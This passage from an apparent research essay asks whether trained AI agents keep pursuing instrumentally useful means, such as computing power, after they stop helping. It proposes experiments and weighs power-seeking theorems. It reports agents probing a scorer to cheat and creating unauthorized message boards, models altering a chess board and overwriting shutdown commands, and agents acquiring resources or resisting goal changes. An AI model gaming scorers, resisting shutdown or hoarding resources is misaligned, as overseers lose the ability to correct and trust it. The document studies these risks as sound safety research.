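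Changing the test could help separate these explanations. If agents knew that nobody would score their work or any other agent's, those seeking a high score should stop investigating the scorer, while those with a leftover drive should continue. If every task were solvable, agents that had been reacting to an impossible task should stop looking for ways to cheat.

The shared messages were part of each agent's context, which helps explain how the attack spread but not why agents in separate runs had started looking for ways to cheat. Researchers also told METR that these models had tended to create unauthorized message boards since at least May. A tendency that recurs across separate runs probably has some basis in the weights, although similar tasks could have prompted the behavior each time.

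METR's investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to examine whether particular reinforcement-learning runs reinforced the misconduct. They could supply the missing control by measuring how much reward agents gained or lost in training when they investigated scorers. If the agents usually gained reward, training strengthened the tendency, as it did in the arithmetic puzzles, and the incident is not an example of an error that went uncorrected because it lost little reward.

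### A test that would measure the whole sequence

None of these studies measures how much harm a tendency does in training and then follows it into situations where it does more. Zhang and colleagues followed an attitude to risk from low stakes to high, but they had trained the model to have that attitude. An experiment on a stale drive could work as follows.

1. Train a model with a correct reward on tasks where one step, such as consulting a reference file, usually helps but is sometimes a slight waste of time.
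2. At the end of training, block this step in the tasks where it is wasteful and measure how much the reward rises. The rise is the tendency's cost in training.
3. In new conversations, tell the model that the file is now useless. If it still consults the file, make doing so more expensive until it stops.
4. Repeat the experiment with models for which unnecessary consultation was more or less costly in training, and with a model that trained without the file.

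The second step would require a lot of data because chance variation hides small losses, as it did for the delivery robot. If a model passes a task about half the time and the tendency lowers its pass rate by one percentage point, researchers would need about 5,000 attempts with the step available and 5,000 with it blocked. By comparison, Arike and colleagues used 20 runs per condition, and Menon and colleagues used 10 in their trading experiments. Researchers could reduce the number of attempts by running the same tasks under both conditions, so that differences in task difficulty cancel out.

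## Whether stale instrumental drives are a distinct risk

Suppose an AI agent rents machines in a data centre to run a large analysis, delivers the results, and then keeps renting more. A stale instrumental drive could explain this. Extra computing power helped the agent finish its training tasks, so it may still pursue computing power when it has no task left. At least four other explanations also fit this behaviour.

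The agent may have learned a proxy that matched the reward perfectly in training. Perhaps the training system gave it one more machine whenever it completed a task, and at no other time. Pursuing "get more machines" then led to the same behaviour as pursuing "complete tasks", even though the machines didn't help the agent complete tasks. The two goals can lead to different behaviour once the agent can rent machines without completing any tasks.

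The reward may instead have been wrong, for instance because the scoring program gave points for machines in use. Designers can seldom rule this out. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a proof by Skalse and colleagues. The proof implies that if an agent may follow any policy, including random ones, then for almost any mismatch between two rewards, some change in policy raises one reward while lowering the other.

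The agent may also be reasoning well towards a wrong goal. If it wants to write as many reports as possible, it needs machines to write them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that nearly any goal produces subgoals, just as someone who wants more blog subscribers has a reason to write an insightful post.

Finally, the agent may be incompetent. It may have failed to register that the analysis is finished.

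| Explanation | Training reward for renting after the task | If told that the task is finished | If told that machines are now useless for every purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale drive | None | Keeps renting | Keeps renting |
| Perfectly correlated proxy | None | Keeps renting | Keeps renting |
| Misspecified reward | High | Keeps renting | Keeps renting |
| Sound reasoning towards a wrong goal | None | Keeps renting | Stops |
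| Incompetence | None | Stops if it had missed the ending | Stops if it understands |

The table assumes that a stale drive has become part of the standard the agent uses to judge its choices. An agent that only had an outdated estimate of what machines are good for would stop when told, and would look much like an incompetent agent.

A stale drive and a perfectly correlated proxy produce the same answers in every column, so telling them apart requires looking at the agent's training. Renting machines costs money, so an agent with a drive to rent them sometimes loses a little reward in training, which pushes against the drive to some extent. A perfectly correlated proxy loses no reward in training, however strong it is. A drive can also be both. In the keys-and-chests game, keys were a genuine means, but training never offered more keys than the agent could use, so a liking for keys never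 reduced its reward.

Existing classifications do not give stale drives a separate category. Ngo and colleagues list three sources of misaligned goals: consistently wrong rewards, fixation on the mechanism that delivers the reward, and spurious correlations between the reward and features of the environment. They put resource acquisition under spurious correlations. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) divides the literature into work on misspecified rewards and goal misgeneralization, and a stale drive would belong to the second group.

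### The case for a separate category

Ngo and colleagues expect training on a wider range of tasks to remove many spurious correlations. This should work for a proxy like the corner of a maze, because other tasks have no cheese in the corner. It should work less well for computing power, which is useful in the other tasks too.

Suppose an agent trains on 1,000 kinds of task, and extra machines help in 600 of them. Training then reinforces renting machines in 600 kinds of task, while it reinforces a trick that works in only one kind just there. Adding another 1,000 similar kinds raises the 600 to 1,200. Information and continued operation are just as widely useful. Ngo and colleagues assume that, other things being equal, an agent is more likely to learn a goal the more consistently it correlates with reward. They compare the result to people's desire for social approval, which evolved because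 approval correlated with reproductive success.

If this is right, an engineer can guess what an agent will overvalue without knowing the details of its training. The general idea of goal misgeneralization is not enough to make that guess, because a proxy could be almost anything that happened to accompany reward.

Slightly overvaluing general resources is also unusually dangerous. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), David Thorstad points out that an agent that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned but hardly a threat. He argues that catastrophe requires something much stronger, such as "rapid swamping", in which an agent could obtain enough of something it values to outweigh the harm of disempowering humanity. In terms of V + δW, δ times the available W must exceed the loss of V. When δ is small, tea is unlikely to meet this condition because people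 can drink only so much of it, but computing power might because its supply could grow by several orders of magnitude after training. Thorstad doubts that training will produce agents like this.

The remedy differs as well. Designers can break an agent's habit of going to the corner by moving the cheese, but training an agent never to acquire resources would make it worse at its work. They have to penalize only the resources it acquires beyond what a task requires, so they need to know how much that is for each task.

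### The case against

An agent trained to rent machines may also learn when to stop. Every training task ends, and if renting past the end incurs even a small fee, each task that trains the agent to rent also trains it to stop. The keys-and-chests agent had no comparable training in when to stop collecting keys.

People seem to learn easily to drop an instrumental goal when it no longer serves its purpose. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* observes that people usually don't drive to the supermarket for chocolate if they know it is gone. Thorstad expects much the same of language models, which train on text covering nearly every area of human knowledge. When he suggested to GPT-4o the idea of collecting keys without opening chests, it replied that this would defeat the purpose of the game.

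The reply is weak evidence about what such a model would do. Ngo and colleagues argue that a capable model may understand what its developers want without adopting it as a goal, because training selects goals for their effect on the training score. The fund-managing models named the right goal and still kept their old stocks. This shows that a correct description of the goal does not guarantee correct behaviour, even if a failure to sell explains their case better than a drive does.

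Evidence from successive stages of training gives the objection some support. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave the same 76 prompts to 16 publicly released versions of the language model OLMo-3-7B-Think, taken from throughout its later training. The prompts invite the model to do things such as evade shutdown, copy itself or hide what it is doing. Another model judged whether each answer showed reasoning of this kind.

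| Stage of training | Share of answers judged instrumental |
|---|---|
| After imitating example answers | 25.0% |
| After training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.2% |
| 200 steps into reinforcement learning | 46.1% |
| 800 steps | 22.4% |
| 1,375 steps | 17.1% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

Between the first stage and the last, 13 prompts went from an instrumental answer to a harmless one, and only 3 went the other way. Random changes would produce a split at least this uneven about 2% of the time. The share of instrumental answers also fell in a larger model from the same family, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

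The early peak is less certain than the eventual fall, because a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers at step 200, compared with 88% for the final model. More importantly, this form of reinforcement learning rewards checkable answers in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where seizing resources or avoiding shutdown would seldom help. The results therefore suggest that reinforcement learning doesn't always strengthen instrumental behaviour, but they don't show what happens when training repeatedly rewards a means to a goal. Alparslan and colleagues also stress that they measured what the model wrote, which doesn't establish that it had a corresponding goal.

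Training might also produce an agent that undervalues resources. If renting too many machines costs more than renting too few, the agent may learn to dislike renting. Across many agents, overvaluing and undervaluing resources would then partly cancel out, but only while resources are scarce.

Suppose the best plan uses 100 machine-hours and the agent's valuation is wrong by 0.01 per hour. An agent that overvalues machines loses at most 0.01 for each extra hour it obtains, and one that undervalues them loses at most 0.01 for each hour it gives up. In training, where at most 200 hours are available, the maximum loss is 1 in both cases. If 1 million hours are available after training, the maximum loss from undervaluing is still 1, because the agent can't give up more than the 100 hours the plan needs. The maximum loss from overvaluing rises to almost 10,000. Undervaluing becomes equally serious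 only if the best plan requires a great many machine-hours.

Another objection is that capable planners have no use for stored drives. If machines serve nearly every goal, a planner can work that out each time, so a learned liking for them would add little to its performance in training. What looks like a drive would then be ordinary reasoning, and the agent would stop seeking machines when they stopped being useful. But planning takes time and computation, so training may still reinforce shortcuts. Better planning also doesn't remove a drive that has already entered the agent's standard.

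### Means that stay tied to their ends

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, give another reason to expect little harm from a goal that remains instrumental. They imagine someone whose only aim is to bake a chocolate cake. She doesn't care if the oven melts once the cake is done, but while she is out fetching cocoa powder, she cares about the oven, eggs and milk because she still needs them. Wanting the cocoa only as a means to the cake therefore limits the damage she will do to get it.

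In their second example, a chef bakes a cake because he wants his restaurant to succeed. All the chefs need clean plates, counter space and money. A chef who cared only about his own cake might seize these things, but this one leaves them available to his colleagues. Wentworth and Lorell suggest building an AI system in which every goal is limited in this way, with no final goal.

Max Harms objected that the chefs cooperate because they share an end, and that a chef devoted to the restaurant might be willing to harm a taxi driver in another city. Wentworth and Lorell had already acknowledged this limit, but they hope that the constraints needed to protect one agent's plans would also protect most other agents' plans. They have not yet worked out the constraints formally.

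One argument for treating stale drives as a distinct risk is that a drive loses the limits its original end supplied. An agent that wants machines only to run an analysis has no reason to ruin the analysis to get them. An agent that maximizes V + δW, where V measures its original ends and W measures what the stale drive pursues, keeps only part of this protection. With δ = 0.01, it would sacrifice something worth 10 in V to gain more than 1,000 units of W. Such a trade may never arise in training.

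### Do power-seeking theorems apply to trained agents?

Some researchers have tried to prove that agents will tend to seek power whatever their goals. Most of the resulting theorems use or extend a model that Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They define the power of a state, s, as

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (best return from s − reward in s)

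The average is over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting the reward in s leaves only what the agent can still achieve, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. For most reward functions, states that lead to more options have at least as much power as states that lead to fewer. A small example illustrates the sense in which this holds.

Suppose a far-sighted agent can shut down permanently or continue to any one of three other states and stay there. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutting down has the highest reward in 6 of them, and continuing is best in the other 18. With 99 other states instead of three, shutting down would be best in only 1% of cases.

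This argument counts reward functions but doesn't show which ones training produces. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar addressed this gap in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) by considering all the goals compatible with the agent's behaviour in training. These goals can assign any rewards to situations the agent has never met, so swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for another unfamiliar state doesn't change the agent's training results. The counting argument then applies to the compatible goals. If the agent is equally likely to learn any of them, it will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation.

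The assumption that each compatible goal is equally likely is hard to defend. In an unfamiliar level of CoinRun, a compatible goal could give the highest reward to any position, so most compatible goals would send the agent neither to the coin nor to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues' agents generally ran to the end, so training evidently favours some compatible goals over others. A defender of the theorem can reply that it needs to predict only whether the agent stays active, which running to the end also requires. But this reply relies on a judgement about which goals training tends to produce, and we can't get that judgement from counting compatible goals alone.

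Thorstad makes a similar criticism of Turner and colleagues' theorem. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives another possible set of values, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have had them. He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. By the theorem's count, most reward functions would favour entering Dreamland. So either designers have an easy way to retire dangerous agents, or counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

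Christian Tarsney, another philosopher, is more sympathetic to the idea that artificial agents will pursue power by default. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), he notes that earlier theorems depend on particular assumptions about rewards and environments, and uses a more general model of choice instead. He concludes that the claim contains "at least an element of truth" but may be of little use for prediction, because we often can't say which of an agent's options offers more power without knowing its goals. The claim is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

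The theorems would not establish that stale drives exist even if every objection to them failed. An agent that acts optimally for its goals drops a means as soon as it stops helping, so the theorems mainly support the other explanation, in which an agent reasons soundly towards a wrong goal. They support the case for stale drives only indirectly, by suggesting why some means would be useful in so many training tasks. Thorstad separates the claim that power would help agents achieve their goals from the claim that they will pursue it. He says that money would help him achieve his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it.

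### What has changed since 2023

In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), Rose Hadshar found strong evidence that AI systems exploit faulty objectives, but called the evidence for goal misgeneralization "more speculative".

- Every example she found came from a demonstration, and none from a system in use. Some demonstrations relied on crude differences between training and testing.
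- Researchers could observe only behaviour, so they could not show that a system had learned a wrong goal.
- A wrong goal can be hard to tell from a lack of ability. For example, a medical system may learn that skin tumours photographed next to a ruler are malignant. One can describe this as skilful pursuit of the wrong target or as poor diagnosis.

She also found strong theoretical arguments for power-seeking but little evidence of it in practice. Her review drew on interviews with six researchers, none of them sceptical of existential risk from AI.

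The complaint about crude differences is weaker now that Abdel Sadek and colleagues have shown that agents can learn the wrong goal even when 1% of their training mazes expose it, so this failure doesn't require a complete gap in training. The complaint about unobservable goals still stands, because attempts to find goals inside networks have had mixed results. Unintended behaviour caused real harm in the Hugging Face attack, but nobody has established that goal misgeneralization was the cause.

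A growing number of experiments have studied power-seeking, but they have not settled what causes it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes two of them. In one, models playing chess against a powerful program sometimes altered the board in their favour, especially when told that they could not win by playing normally. Altering the board helped them win, so a stale drive isn't needed to explain it. In the other, models were told to shut down partway through a series of maths problems, and sometimes overwrote the shutdown command. Staying on was also useful, because it let them solve the remaining problems. To test for a stale drive, researchers could give the order after the last problem, when staying on serves no purpose.

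Azarm and Wei (2026), in *SysAdmin*, looked for spontaneous power-seeking in more ordinary work. They put seven frontier models in charge of a simulated Linux system across 2,800 tasks and checked for behaviours including self-preservation and acquiring resources. After correcting for errors in the automated judging, they estimated that the rate of power-seeking ranged from 0 to about 5%, depending on the model. Their method detected power-seeking every time they explicitly prompted models to do it, so it was probably not missing obvious cases. Exploiting flaws in the task and resisting changes to goals were more pronounced problems.

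These low rates are some evidence against a strong general drive for resources, but weaker evidence against a small δ, which might have no visible effect until an agent can obtain far more than it needs. Resistance to a change of goal is also ambiguous evidence, because an agent that reasons well has reason to protect whatever goal it has.

### A test to separate the explanations

A test needs to measure the drive in training and predict the loss it will cause later. Suppose an agent has a budget of B machine-hours for each task. It can spend c hours on the work, which adds √c to V, or hold hours in reserve. In most training tasks, reserved hours speed up a second stage. The other tasks, which the instructions clearly identify, have no second stage, so reserved hours are wasted.

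In these one-stage tasks, the budget is usually 100 hours, but in one of every 100 tasks it is 169 hours. An agent that values each reserved hour at δ = 0.04 spends everything when the budget is 100. When the budget is 169, it spends about 156 hours and reserves 13, so it gets a V of 12.5 instead of the 13 it would get by spending everything. It loses 3.8% of V in that task and about 0.04% on average across all tasks.

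Researchers can calculate δ from the point at which the agent stops spending, because 1/(2√156) is about 0.04. For budgets above that point, the predicted share of V lost is

1 − 1/(2δ√B)

They can then start from a one-stage task with a budget of 169 hours and change one thing at a time.

| Change | Predicted share of V lost |
|---|---|
| None | 3.8% |
| The work becomes twice as valuable, and the liking for reserves stays the same | 0% |
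| Both the work's value and the liking double | 3.8% |
| The agent does ten separate tasks in a row | 3.8% |
| The budget rises to 400 hours | 37.5% |
| The budget rises to 10,000 hours | 87.5% |

Next, the researchers run a devaluation test without feedback, telling the agent that the system will delete all reserved hours when the task ends. An agent reasoning towards another goal should stop reserving hours if they can no longer serve that goal, while an agent with a drive to reserve them should continue.

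The researchers need two comparison groups. In the first, reserves never help, but the training system adds an hour to the reserve whenever the agent completes a task, so the reserve is a perfectly correlated proxy for task completion. The second group trains without reserves. Each group should contain many separately trained agents, since two agents with the same training can learn different goals. To rule out a misspecified reward, the researchers must confirm that no group earns reward for wasted hours.

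Three results would count against the hypothesis. If most agents stop reserving hours when they learn that the hours are useless, they were acting on an outdated estimate or another goal, not a stale drive. If agents that trained without reserves hoard just as much, learning to use reserves did not cause the hoarding. If the agents with the proxy hoard just as much, the danger may be real, but the past usefulness of reserving hours adds nothing to it, and stale drives are not a distinct risk.

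The loss might also not follow the predicted curve. An agent that wants a reserve of at most 50 hours would behave identically at 169 hours, but at 10,000 it would lose only 0.25% of V. If most agents were like this, small errors would stay small as options grew. If the loss instead rose sharply over ten separate tasks, the cause would probably be confusion in unfamiliar conditions, since a fixed liking for reserves would not change the proportion lost.

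Researchers should also check the two-stage tasks, where an agent can reserve too little as well as too much. If both errors were equally common, that would undermine the claim that training tends to make agents overvalue useful means. Finally, researchers could make the 169-hour tasks ten times as common in training. If δ did not fall, the error's effect on training performance would not explain why it survives. If δ fell to zero even when such tasks were very rare, training would be correcting errors that barely affect performance after all.
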